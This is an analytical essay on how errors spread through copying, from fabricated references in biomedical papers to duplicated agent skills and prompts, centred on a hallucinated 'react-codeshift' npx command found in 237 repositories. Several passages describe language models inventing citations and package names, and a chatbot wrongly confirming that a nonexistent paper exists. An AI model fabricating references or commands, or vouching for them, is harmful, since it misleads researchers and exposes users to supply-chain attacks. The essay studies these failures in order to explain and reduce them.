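Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues classified references one by one in a research letter to *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method, though it wrongly calls the letter a systematic review. Many references in PubMed Central carry an identifier that points to a specific record. The team's software compared that record with the reference. If the two disagreed, and filters didn't explain the mismatch, the software searched four databases for the title. The team counted a reference as an error if its title turned up under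 a different identifier, and as fabricated if the title turned up nowhere. They estimated the system's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of its findings would be a false alarm.

In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. That rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase overall, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Many news reports give a twelvefold rise, which is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from about 4 in 2023 to 51 at the end of 2025.

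Both audits found the steepest rise beginning in mid-2024, but their rates differ widely. The Topaz team's rate for the end of 2025 works out at about 0.013% of the references they checked. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was 0.27%, about twenty times as high. Much of the gap probably comes from references that the Topaz team left out. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only with a false one or one belonging to another paper. The team also didn't estimate how many fabrications their system missed, as Practical Neurology notes, so their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' excess, however, may include some real works that the databases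 haven't indexed.

### How an invented paper gets a Google Scholar entry

An author who doubts a reference will often look for it in Google Scholar, but an entry there doesn't prove that the paper exists. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar extracts the reference lists from the academic documents it collects and tries to match each reference to a document it already has. If it finds no match, it can create an entry labeled as a citation, using only the details in other papers' reference lists. This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented paper can also get an entry because people have cited it, and that entry displays a citation count like any other.

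Tay calls a citation to a nonexistent work a "ghost reference", and one such reference had reached 43 citations. Its supposed authors had written about similar subjects, but not this paper. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that had merely cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake after finding a social media post that exposed it.

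There are other cases like Tay's. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences and found 295 with at least one reference that they couldn't trace to a real work, 275 of them from 2025. One of the nonexistent works cited had a Google Scholar entry, and another paper had also cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a steep increase since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations. Topaz said in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that some invented references now appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

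These entries can also cause audits to undercount invented references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. That rule protects obscure but real works, but it also accepts invented papers that have been cited often enough, probably including the one with 43 citations.

### Repeated invention or copying

When two authors cite the same nonexistent paper, one may have copied the citation from the other, or both may have copied it from Google Scholar. Each may also have asked a language model for references on the same topic and received the same invented citation.

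A shared invented title is weaker evidence of copying than a shared misprint. People make such varied slips that coincidence was an unlikely explanation in the misprint studies, but language models may be less varied. The same model can give similar answers to similar questions, and the names it attaches to invented papers follow a pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references named identifiable researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references.

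None of the audits can separate the two. The Topaz team couldn't determine what caused the fabrications they found. They mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) as possible causes. Because of the rule about Google Scholar, Zhao and colleagues mostly counted titles that few other papers cite, so their count is closer to the misprint model's M, the rate of new errors, than to the rate of copying.

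The dates of the papers that cite a ghost reference sometimes help show how it originated. Some of the papers citing Tay's ghost are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may have created it by misremembering a paper or merging two real ones. But Tay warns that these papers come from very poor sources and that even their dates may be wrong.

Arbitrary details are better evidence of a common source. Sakai and colleagues found that a wrong identifier for a real paper had spread to hundreds of later citations. As with the misprints, most of the citing authors must have taken it, directly or indirectly, from the same place. That source may have been a faulty database entry, which reference software can import without the author seeing another paper's reference list.

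A language model could also be the common source, if it learned an invented reference from the papers it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues expect this to happen. Tay doubts it because any single invented reference makes up a tiny part of the training data. He suggests checking whether models produce known old invented references more often than chance would predict, but had found no study that tried this.

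## How skills, instruction files and prompts are copied between projects

A typical SKILL.md is more than a thousand tokens long, so if two match exactly, one is almost certainly a copy of the other, or both come from a common source. Researchers can therefore measure the copying of skills more directly than Simkin and Roychowdhury could measure the copying of citations. When two authors cite the same invented paper, the match is weaker evidence of copying, because each may have got the citation from a language model.

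### Identical files

Destefanis and colleagues built the GitSkills dataset by searching public GitHub for files named SKILL.md. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, so they split the search by file size into ranges small enough to retrieve completely. In July 2026 the search found 3,797,117 files in 282,200 repositories. These files contained 1,877,981 distinct texts, and the other 1,919,136 files (50.5%) were exact duplicates.

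Forks, which are users' copies of whole GitHub repositories, don't explain this figure. GitHub's search includes a fork only if it has more stars (users' bookmarks) than the original, so most forks never entered the dataset. The comparison covers only SKILL.md, so skills with identical SKILL.md files may have different scripts.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, did the same subtraction on skills listed on SkillsMP, an online marketplace, and got a much lower rate. They retrieved 155,547 skills, dropped those with almost no text, and compared the remaining 137,470. Of these, 20,016 (14.6%) were redundant exact copies.

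The two rates differ partly because GitSkills includes every file at every location. A project that keeps the same skill in one folder for Claude Code and in another for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adds a duplicate to GitSkills even if nobody else has copied it. A marketplace has less reason to list both copies. The 50.5% therefore doesn't measure how many skills passed from one owner to another.

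An incomplete collection also understates duplication. Suppose a skill has ten identical copies on GitHub. A complete collection would contain nine redundant files, but one that included a tenth of the copies would on average contain a single copy and no duplicates. Zhu and colleagues analyzed less than a tenth of the more than 2 million listings they report for SkillsMP, so they would have found fewer duplicates even if people copied skills there just as often.

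### Copies that someone has changed

Exact matching misses a copy as soon as someone changes one character, so Zhu and colleagues wrote SkillReuse, a program that looks for clones, meaning pairs of skills with similar content. It splits each SKILL.md into header, prose and code, and scores how closely the vocabulary of each part matches that of the same part in another skill. A statistical model combines these scores with the similarity of the full texts and of their layouts to estimate the probability that the two skills are clones. With a probability cutoff of 0.80, 66.8% of the 137,470 skills had at least one clone, and with a cutoff of 0.60, 89.0% did.

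In one pair, the second author had moved all 26 blocks of code out of a security-testing skill and replaced its instructions with links to 24 smaller skills. The header still named the original author, which revealed where the text came from.

Most pairs have no such detail, and Zhu and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't prove copying. Two people who write skills for the same tool may use much the same words. SkillReuse can also flag unrelated pairs. In a test on 300 pairs, half of them unrelated, about 98% of those it flagged at the 0.80 cutoff were real clones. In the marketplace, however, it scored about 5 billion pairs and flagged 1.06 million. If it wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in 10,000, about 500,000 of those clones would be false, nearly half the total. A test with 150 unrelated pairs is far too small to detect such a low error rate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that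 the program may be less precise on the full collection.

They also found that 95.3% of clone pairs joined skills by different authors. This is good evidence that clones are not mainly people's copies of their own work, but the percentage mostly describes the skills with the most copies because it counts pairs. A skill held by ten authors produces 45 pairs, and one held by a hundred produces 4,950. Accounts that republish other people's skills in large numbers don't explain most of the cloning. When Zhu and colleagues removed the ten largest accounts, 56.1% of skills still had a clone.

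Zhu and colleagues' estimate of how many different skills exist is weaker. They put two skills in the same cluster if a chain of clone pairs connects them, which reduces the 137,470 skills to 56,043 clusters. If skill A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together, even if A and C have little in common. The largest cluster contains 61,651 skills, 45% of the collection. That many skills form about 1.9 billion pairs, but SkillReuse found only 1.06 million clone pairs in the whole collection, so at least 99.9% of the pairs in this cluster are not clones by the program's own standard. An error in one of these skills is therefore very little evidence of an error in most of the others. Chaining also raises the estimate of redundancy, which Zhu and colleagues call conservative because their cutoff is strict.

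### From a registry into projects

Gao and colleagues asked a narrower question, which was what happens to a registry's skills when projects adopt them. They took 18,463 skills with at least 20 installs from skills.sh and compared them with 23,199 skills in ordinary GitHub projects. For each pair with the same name, they calculated

similarity = 2L / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two texts in characters, and L is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1. Gao and colleagues treated a score above 0.1 as a sign of reuse. This sounds lenient, but they checked 30 pairs just above the cutoff, between 0.1 and 0.3, and judged 28 to be real reuse. All 30 of the pairs they checked below the cutoff were independent.

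They found 3,709 links, and in 70.3% of them the project's copy scored at least 0.99. These copies are nearly verbatim, but they may not contain every error in the original. An adopter could replace 50 characters in a 5,000-character skill, enough to correct a wrong command, and the copy would still score 0.99.

Gao and colleagues then tracked the 2,462 linked skills that concerned software engineering and found that 53% never changed after adoption. The histories end in May 2026, when the format was less than seven months old, so some of these copies had little time to need a change. But skills without a link to the registry were also young, and 61% of them had changed at least once, which suggests that people maintain skills they wrote more than skills they copied.

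About a quarter of the 2,462 copies differed noticeably from the registry version when first copied. Gao and colleagues read 188 of these to see how adopters, or agents working for them, had adapted them. Nearly half had a new layout. About a third had different pointers to documents and other resources, and one Android skill named a different software library to match the one its project used. Only 5.9% of the altered copies had changes to the instructions for handling failures, so an error in those instructions would usually have been copied too.

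In 33 of the 188 altered copies, adopters also changed the information about where the skill came from or how others may distribute it, typically by deleting the registry's license and the author's name. This need not be deceptive, since these details may look unnecessary in a private copy. But the next person who copies the skill can't identify the original author from the file.

To concentrate on real projects, Gao and colleagues excluded repositories that looked like catalogs and any repository with more than 18 skills, so their study leaves out one major copying route. Among the remaining skills, 16.0% matched one in the skills.sh registry, 76.0% didn't, and the rest had no name to match. Some of the unmatched skills may be renamed copies or come from elsewhere.

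### Who copied from whom

GitSkills shows which repositories hold a skill, but not which had it first. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) recovered the order from the repositories' histories. Git saves changes in dated batches called commits, so the commit that first added a skill to a repository shows when the repository adopted it. Seddik collected 2,193,119 adoptions from October 2025 onward.

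Dates alone don't identify the source of a copied skill, because hundreds of repositories may already hold it. Seddik therefore looked at which skills arrived together. A commit counts as a copy event if it adds at least ten skill files and a single earlier repository already held at least half of the added skills that existed elsewhere. That repository is presumed to be the source. Versions linked by edits count as the same skill in this comparison.

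Suppose a commit adds 40 skills, 30 of which already exist on GitHub, and one earlier repository holds 24 of the 30. Seddik would record that repository as the source of the 24 and treat the other 16 as individual adoptions. A single shared skill could have come from anywhere, but 24 added at once were probably copied as a set. This method doesn't trace small copies, so if someone copies three skills from a colleague, the network shows no connection between the two people.

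#### Why people copy whole catalogs

Seddik found that developers copied whole catalogs or large bundles of skills into their repositories far more often than they adopted single skills. The study did not ask them why, but convenience is a likely reason. Copying an entire folder takes no more work than copying one skill from it, whereas choosing among the skills means reading them. Keeping unused skills also seems to have little downside, because most of their text stays out of the context until a task requires it.

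People who copy this way probably haven't checked everything. A hundred skills of the median length in Gao and colleagues' registry sample total about 170,000 tokens, as much text as a long novel. One commit can add a hundred skills that nobody in the project has opened, whereas an author in the misprint studies had to copy references one at a time and could have looked up each source.

#### A few sources for most copies

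A small number of repositories supplied almost all the copies that Seddik traced. Skills spread much less evenly than references do in Simkin and Roychowdhury's model. Seddik modeled how a repository chooses the source of a bundle and found that the chance of choosing a source rises with the number of earlier copies from it, raised to the power of 1.64. Other things equal, a source with twice as many earlier copies is about three times as likely to be chosen next.

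Seddik also fitted a negative binomial distribution, which epidemiologists use for diseases that a few people pass on to many others. Its parameter k measures how uneven the spread is, and a smaller k means more uneven. The estimate for skills is 0.086. If each adoption led to m further copies on average, the share that led to none would be

(1 + m/k)^(−k)

For an average of one, this gives about 80%, compared with 37% if copies were spread at random. An error in an ordinary repository will therefore usually not spread, but the same error in a popular source can reach hundreds of projects. The skill web-design-guidelines, for example, reached 972 adopters over 12 generations of copies.

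The concentration is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the ten-file rule excludes the small copies that people take from each other's projects. Most of the top sources without stars were ordinary projects rather than catalogs.

#### What the validation shows

Seddik tested the method on 1,534 folders for which an installation tool had recorded where and when it fetched the skill. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases. The recorded source had the skill before the adopter did in 99.1% of cases, so the order of events is reliable. But the method identified the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases.

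Seddik explains that the method treats the earlier repository with the most skills in common as the source, and that this is usually a catalog. Seddik therefore concludes that the results show how skills were distributed, not who wrote them. A catalog may be the presumed source of thousands of copies even if its owner wrote none of the skills.

The low match rate may be a bigger problem than this explanation suggests. An installer's record describes the route a skill took, not who wrote it, so a mismatch could mean that the method got the route wrong. It could also mean that someone copied a folder with its old record still inside, so the record describes an earlier step. Until someone separates these cases, the network is good evidence of when skills spread and how often large sets moved together, but weaker evidence that a particular repository supplied a particular copy.

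Dating the skills still corrects some errors that a snapshot would produce. A repository can appear to be a major source because it shares many skills with others, even if it acquired them late. When Seddik credited repositories only for skills they held first, 7 of the original top 20 stayed in the top 20.

#### Repositories that share nothing

In Seddik's network, 64.2% of repositories share no skill with any other, even though half the files in the dataset are copies. Both figures can be true because the first counts repositories and the second counts files. A catalog with thousands of skills and a repository with a single homemade skill each count as one repository, but the catalog has far more effect on the percentage of files that are copies.

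Seddik doesn't explain the 64.2%. The most likely reason is that many people write skills for their own project's commands and folders, and these skills are of little use elsewhere. The 76.0% of project skills that Gao and colleagues couldn't match to the registry fit this explanation. Some skills that seem unrelated to any others may also be copies from private or deleted repositories, or copies changed so much that they no longer resemble the original.

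#### Errors that copying creates

Copying can also make a correct instruction wrong without changing its text. Each coding agent has its own tools, and a skill written for one may name a tool that another lacks. Seddik found that skills in folders for other agents often name tools that only Claude Code provides, and confirmed all 56 cases checked by hand. About a third of copies between agents' folders now cross from one agent to another, so there are many opportunities for this error. Comparing the copy with its source wouldn't reveal it, since the two are identical.

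### Instruction files

People copy instruction files much less than skills. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars in October 2026. About a quarter had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder. Counting both files as one set where a project had both gave 5,998 sets to analyze. Of these, only 1.0% were near-duplicates of another owner's file, and 3.4% shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners.

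The purpose of these files probably explains much of the difference, since commands written for one project would often fail immediately in another. The sample may also matter, since small projects could copy more than popular ones. A paragraph counted as shared only if it appeared in files from at least three owners, so text that passed from one project to just one other didn't count.

Identical text in these files often comes from a common source rather than from one project copying another. In 15.8% of the sets, there are signs that a coding agent's setup command generated the first version. Another 93 sets contain a block that a programming tool inserted. The web framework Next.js, for example, adds a warning that its current commands may differ from those in the model's training data. Two owners who have never seen each other's projects can therefore have the same sentence, and a mistake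 in the generator or tool would reach both.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) found more duplication in rules for Cursor, an AI code editor. These rules serve the same purpose as an instruction file but can be split across several files. Across 401 repositories, 28.7% of lines were exact duplicates. That figure isn't directly comparable with Zarzycki's 3.4%, because two people can easily write the same short line independently but are unlikely to write the same whole paragraph by coincidence. A few repositories also raise the total. Excluding complete duplicates, the average repository had 16.3% duplicated lines, but the ten highest were above 96%.

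Jiang and Nam examined the duplicated lines by hand and could often tell where the lines came from. Some came from public template collections, some from projects with a similar setup, and some from the documentation of software the project used. One project had copied the line "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the makers of that software. The line names version 3, so it will be out of date if the project moves to a later version. General instructions to the model were duplicated more than descriptions of the project, as one would expect if people copy the parts that seem to apply everywhere.

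One rule file contained the words "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern", evidently the start of a chatbot's reply. Whoever saved the file either didn't read that line or didn't mind it. This is the closest example in these studies to a repeated misprint, because both suggest how carefully someone read the text.

### Prompts

There is less evidence on copied prompts because people paste them into private chats, where researchers can't observe them, and companies rarely publish their full system prompts. Two studies cover what has become public.

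Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies and other providers for *Configuration, Not Conscience*. Most were leaked or reconstructed. To look for copying between providers, they took 95 representative prompts, listed every run of five consecutive words in each, and calculated what share of one prompt's runs also appeared in another.

High overlap was limited to a few pairs. RooCode, a coding agent, shared 54% of its runs with Cline, which is unsurprising because it began as an open fork of Cline's code. A prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy shared 50% with Cline and introduced the assistant with the same sentence except for the name. Prompts for Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant shared 40%. Patsakis and colleagues note that it's impossible to tell from the text of this last pair whether one influenced the other or both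 followed a common convention.

Other prompts had similar content but almost no wording in common. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and GitHub Copilot CLI scored 0.893 out of 1 on a measure of similar meaning, but only 0.001 on shared wording. Companies that build similar products may need similar instructions. They may also have rewritten each other's ideas, which this method can't detect.

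The leaked texts may be incomplete or altered, which limits even the word-for-word comparisons. Patsakis and colleagues could check five leaked Anthropic prompts against versions the company had published. On average, the leaks contained 76% of the published wording, but for one model the leak contained 38%. Several collectors often saved the same leak, so identical files in the collection aren't evidence that companies copied from each other.

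Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, studied 24,800 prompts that people had chosen to share in 92 repositories created between December 2021 and December 2023. They found that 10.1% were exact duplicates, mostly within the same repository. Only 661, or 2.7% of all the prompts, were duplicates across repositories. Eight repositories held about 91% of the prompts, so the result depends heavily on a few collections. The result also predates the skill format, and exact matching misses adapted prompts.

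The origins of prompts were as hard to trace as those of skills. Only five of the 67 repositories that were general prompt collections credited authors in any form, and Li and colleagues found it difficult to confirm those credits. They also found at least one apparent spelling error in 55.2% of the prompts. Repeated typos could help trace copied prompts, much as misprints helped trace citations, but Li and colleagues didn't look for the same errors in different repositories.

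## One invented command in 237 repositories, and what the misprint model says about it

The best-documented repeated error in shared skills is a command that runs `react-codeshift`, a package that didn't exist. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found references to it in 237 GitHub repositories and traced them to one source. The case closely resembles a repeated misprint, and the misprint model is useful for working out how much checking it takes to stop an error from spreading. But dividing one error by 237 copies doesn't show that almost nobody checked the command.

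### Two real names merged into one

React is a code library for building web interfaces. Programmers often upgrade old React code with codemods, which are scripts that rewrite code automatically. Two real packages help with this: jscodeshift, which Yarn's *jscodeshift* describes as a toolkit for running codemods over many files, and react-codemod, a set of ready-made codemods for React. According to npm's *react-codemod*, a programmer runs one by typing `npx react-codemod`, the codemod's name and the location of the code. npx is npm's command for running a package, and it offers to download any package that isn't already on the computer. The name "react-codeshift" blends the names of the two packages.

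Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the blended name to a commit dated October 17, 2025, the day after Anthropic introduced the skill format. The commit added 47 skills to the wshobson/agents catalog. At least two of them, react-modernization and dependency-upgrade, included instructions for agents to run the nonexistent package. An early copy of the catalog, GitHub's *Claude Code Plugins*, also lists 47 skills, across 14 plugins, on its front page.

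Eriksen states as fact that a language model wrote the skills, and he saw no sign that a person had reviewed them. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, a later article from the same company, presents the model's role as a guess. It's a good guess because, in a study Durnas cites of 16 models and 576,000 code samples, 38% of the invented package names were blends of this kind. The catalog had another fault typical of unchecked generated text. In March 2026 its maintainer, Hobson (2026), removed references to supporting files from 115 skills because nobody had ever created the files.

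A careful reader could have spotted the false command. In SkillsCat's *react-modernization*, an old copy of the skill, one line installs the real jscodeshift and the next command runs `react-codeshift` instead. Running the command would also have exposed the error, because npm had no package by that name until January 2026.

Even so, the command spread for three months. Eriksen reports that about 100 repositories kept the skill at the same file path as the original, and one user copied it into more than 30 of their repositories. A handful of people moved it to different folders. Someone translated it into Japanese, and one repository replaced `npx` with `bunx`, another program for running packages. These groups add up to roughly 140 repositories. Eriksen doesn't break down the other hundred or so, though he describes the spread as almost entirely direct forks.

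The catalog's own version later changed. According to Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated security audit, by February 16, 2026 the skill ran jscodeshift with a script from the react-codemod repository. The corrected command used both tools whose names the model had apparently merged.

### What the downloads show

On January 14, 2026, Eriksen published an empty npm package under the name so that an attacker couldn't take it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. He says mirrors and security scanners normally download a new package 60 to 100 times on its first day and not at all afterward, so he attributes the 12 later downloads to agents following the skill.

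Agents may well have caused the downloads, but the evidence is thin. A download count doesn't show who made the request, which could have come from a person who typed the command from the skill or a scanner that arrived late. In *npx Confusion*, a study of 128 package names that people used but nobody had registered, Eriksen (2026) treats totals below about 100 as probably all noise. By that rule, the 86 downloads of react-codeshift would probably be noise too. The daily pattern may be more informative than the total, but he gives no daily counts for a comparable package. Aikido also sells protection against packages like this one, so independent evidence would help.

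### Why 1/237 doesn't measure checking

The simple ratio from the misprint studies is distinct errors divided by total errors (D/T). For the invented command it is 1/237, or 0.4%, compared with 23% for the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper.

However, the 23% came from all the misprints in citations to that paper, including those that appeared only once, whereas Eriksen reported on react-codeshift because it had spread. The most common misprint alone, which appeared 78 times, would have given a ratio of 1/78, or 1.3%. A fair ratio would need to count every error in a large set of skills, including those that nobody copied.

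The 237 repositories also don't represent 237 decisions. The owner of a fork may never have seen the skill. Simkin and Roychowdhury had a milder version of this problem with authors who repeated their own misprints. The effect is much larger here:

| What counts as a decision | T | D/T |
|---|---|---|
| Every repository | 237 | 0.4% |
| The same, with one user's 30 copies counted once | 208 | 0.5% |
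| The same, without the roughly 100 copies at the original path | 108 | 0.9% |
| Only people who visibly did something with this skill | perhaps 10 | 10% |

The last row is a rough guess based on Eriksen's descriptions. The result varies more than twentyfold depending on what counts as a decision, so we can't infer much from it about how people behave.

GitHub's search leaves out most forks, so some of the 100 "forks" may be separate uploads of the same files. The catalog had 3,507 forks when a skill directory listed it (Agent Skills, *React Modernization*). Some of these will date from before the command was added or after it was removed, but the number of repositories that held the command at some point could be well above 237.

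The possibility that models invented the command independently is a smaller problem. Models do invent the same package name repeatedly, and *HalluSquatting Turns AI Hallucinations Into a Deterministic Supply Chain Attack* (Callahan, 2026), a trade-press report, puts the consistency as high as 85%. Durnas describes an earlier case in which models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli that didn't exist. A researcher uploaded an empty package under that name in early 2024, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had also copied the false installation command into the front page of one of its public repositories, so the same error spread both by reinvention and by copying. Reinvention could plausibly explain two projects that shared only the words `npx react-codeshift`, but it can't explain a hundred repositories with the same skill at the same four-folder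 path.

The two copies with edited text are the most informative. In one, somebody replaced `npx` with `bunx` but left the false name in the command. The other is a translation, and the translator must also have worked through the file. Both editors resemble the researchers who reworded the description of a statistics test but kept its wrong number, except that a program or an agent could have made both of these changes without a person reading the line.

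#### What checking has to mean here

In the misprint model, R is the chance that a citer consults the original. That definition doesn't work for react-codeshift because the original skill was wrong, so someone who compared a copy with wshobson/agents would have found that they matched. For skills, R has to be the chance that an adopter verifies the instruction, for instance by looking up the package on npm or running the command.

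Eriksen's search for the false command couldn't measure this, because the results would omit anyone who had adopted the skill and corrected the line. Simkin and Roychowdhury knew the total number of citations, including correct ones, but nobody has counted the adopters of react-modernization who had the right command while the catalog still had the wrong one.

### Two illustrations

The model can still illustrate the effects of different amounts of checking. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates for real skills.

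#### Copying concentrates errors

Suppose 10,000 projects (N = 10,000) each hold an instruction for the same job. A share R of them work out the instruction from the documentation and get it wrong 1% of the time (M = 0.01). The rest copy a randomly chosen existing version without adding mistakes. In this cut-and-paste version of the misprint model, the average number of wrong copies is NM and the number of distinct errors is NMR. If the first version also has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is 100 wrong copies whatever R is.

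The number of distinct errors does depend on R. If half the projects consult the documentation, there are about 50 distinct errors, with an average of two copies each. If only 5% do, there are about 5, with an average of 20 copies each. More copying reduces the number of distinct errors but leaves the average total number of erroneous copies unchanged.

That average also hides a difference in risk, which appears when the cases with a correct first version are separated from those with a wrong one:

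| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct errors | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong copies, overall average | 100 | 100 |
| Average if the first version is right | 99 | 36 |
| Average if the first version is wrong | 212 | about 6,500 |

When half the projects work from the documentation, a bad start roughly doubles the number of wrong copies. When few do, copying usually turns out better than its average result, but one time in a hundred most of the projects end up with the same error. Someone who has never had trouble with copying may be right that it has served them well so far.

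The illustration optimistically assumes that people who don't copy consult the documentation. Someone who generates a skill may neither copy nor consult anything, a case the misprint model doesn't cover. Mistakes in generated skills may also not be independent. The 115 skills with missing files probably all got that fault from the same way of generating skills.

#### How fast corrections dilute an error

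The second illustration starts with a wrong first version, as in the react-codeshift case. Each new adopter picks one of the existing copies at random. With probability c, the adopter checks the command and ensures their own copy is correct. Otherwise, they copy what they found without introducing new errors.

The second copy is wrong with probability 1 − c. After that, each new copy lowers the expected share of wrong copies by a factor of 1 − c/n, where n is the number of copies including the new one. Multiplying these factors together up to N copies gives approximately

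wrong share ≈ N^(−c) / Γ(2 − c)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. It lies between 0.89 and 1 in this formula, so the result depends almost entirely on N^(−c). The same term appears in Simkin and Roychowdhury's exact solution, where it describes how the influence of the correct first citation fades. In this case the first version is wrong, but its influence fades in the same way.

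With 237 copies, the expected share of wrong copies is 60% if one in ten adopters checks the command (c = 0.1), 36% if one in five does (c = 0.2) and 7% if half do (c = 0.5). The error nearly disappears when half of them check because people also copy the corrected versions. At c = 0.1, the number of copies would have to grow about a thousandfold to halve that share, compared with fourfold at c = 0.5.

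These are averages, and the first few adopters strongly influence the outcome. At c = 0.1, there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten corrects anything, leaving the eleventh with only wrong versions to choose from.

### Where skills differ from citations

Both illustrations assume that adopters choose copies at random. In practice a few sources supply most copied skills, and react-codeshift seems to have spread mainly from the catalog itself. If everyone copies from one source that stays wrong, nobody benefits from anyone else's correction, so the wrong share stays at 1 − c however many copies people make. That is 90% for c = 0.1 and 50% for c = 0.5, compared with 60% and 7% in the illustrations. But one repair at the source makes every later copy right.

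This difference makes it impossible to infer the amount of checking from the 237 wrong copies. If all the adopters copied from the catalog, there would be about 263 copies in total at c = 0.1 and 474 at c = 0.5. If they copied from each other at random, there would be about 420 at c = 0.1 and 44,000 at c = 0.5. To choose between these possibilities, someone would have to find the copies of react-modernization that people made before the catalog changed and count how many have the right command or lack the line.

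Bulk copying causes a different problem, because the rate of checking can be low among copied skills but high among the skills people use. A person who copied wshobson/agents after the October commit got at least 47 skills at once. If they use only five and check each one first, about 90% of the skills in their repository are still unchecked.

Many copies may never be used. A skill has no effect until an agent loads it, whereas a printed citation counts as a citation even if nobody reads it. The early copy of the catalog with 47 skills has no stars, and the installation command on its front page fetches the plugins from the original catalog, so a visitor who runs it gets the original plugins instead of the copies. The path in Tessl's *react-modernization* shows that another project keeps the corrected version of that skill among its test files. A search would count that file like any other,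 although the project probably uses it only for testing software.

Installation counts vary just as widely. The skills.sh registry's *react-modernization* (2026) lists 8,800 installs of the skill from the original catalog, while a copy on the same registry has 48. The registry first recorded both on January 20, 2026, less than four weeks before the audit that found the corrected command, so most of the 8,800 installs may be of a version without the error.

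For Eriksen's other unregistered names, too, the number of references was a poor indicator of use. He found 133 GitHub results for git-scripts-pre-push, but the package had only 93 downloads, about what scanners alone would produce. Two other names, mikro-orm-esm and vue-demi-switch, had 80 results each but 314 and 1,166 downloads, respectively.

The biggest difference from citations is that agents execute the text. A wrong page number can stay in a reference list for decades without causing an error message, but before January 14 every attempt to run `react-codeshift` would have failed. Each use of the skill therefore tested the command, which should make errors like this one easier to catch than misprints. But the error message appears in one user's session, and the file changes only if someone edits it. An agent that had followed the skill's instruction to install jscodeshift could use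 that instead, finish the job and leave the false line for the next user.

The outcome of the test can also change while the text stays the same. When Eriksen published his empty package, the old copies began to refer to a real package, though it still couldn't do the job. Checking only whether the package exists would have caught the error in December but would miss it now. Eriksen advises skill authors to also check who published a package, and only that second check would help with these copies.

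## Signs of popularity and what tests of skills and prompts found

skills.sh lists 8,800 installs for react-modernization, a skill that for months told agents to run a package that didn't exist. The install count doesn't show this error. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) observe in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* that people choosing among thousands of skills often go by popularity, ranking, the developer's reputation or the look of the documentation. skills.sh ranks skills by usage but warns that it can't guarantee their quality or security.

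| Sign | What it measures | Why it can be high without a check |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | Accounts that bookmarked a repository | People can star a repository before trying anything in it, and one star covers every skill in a catalog |
| Install count | Installations | Installing a skill doesn't require reading or using it, and people who give up on it usually stay in the count |
| Place in a curated list | A list owner's decision to include the skill | The owner may have read only the description, or copied another list |
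| Known author | The author's record on other work | A good programmer can publish a skill that a model wrote and nobody tried |
| Marketplace score | A rating, often of the skill's text or security | The rater may never have run the skill on a real task |
| Presence in many projects | Copies | One commit can bring in a whole catalog |

These signs also reinforce each other. A skill ranked near the top by installs gets more visitors and therefore more installs, and list owners notice skills that already have stars. A skill that does well on all six signs may do so because of one early burst of attention, much as dozens of citations for the lichen figure went back to a single lecture.

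### Fake stars

Some GitHub stars don't show that a person was interested in the repository. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes StarScout, a program that looks for accounts with almost no other activity and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. It flagged about six million stars, and most of these suspected fakes promoted short-lived malicious repositories. One repository looked like a blockchain application but contained code that stole cryptocurrency, and at least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake.

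The study came out before the skill format existed, so it can't show whether anyone has bought stars for skill catalogs. Honest errors can spread without fake stars, since a genuine star may come from someone who liked the description and meant to try the skill later.

### Marketplace scores

*Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratings of 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces. SkillHub scores skills out of ten on six qualities, including practicality and clarity, and most of its scores are near the top of the scale. Even on innovation, the weakest quality, only 6% of skills scored 5 or below. SkillNet rates skills as Good, Average or Poor. It rated none of them Poor for safety and only 0.5% Poor for executability (whether an agent can run the skill as written). SkillsMP, the largest source in the study, publishes no ratings.

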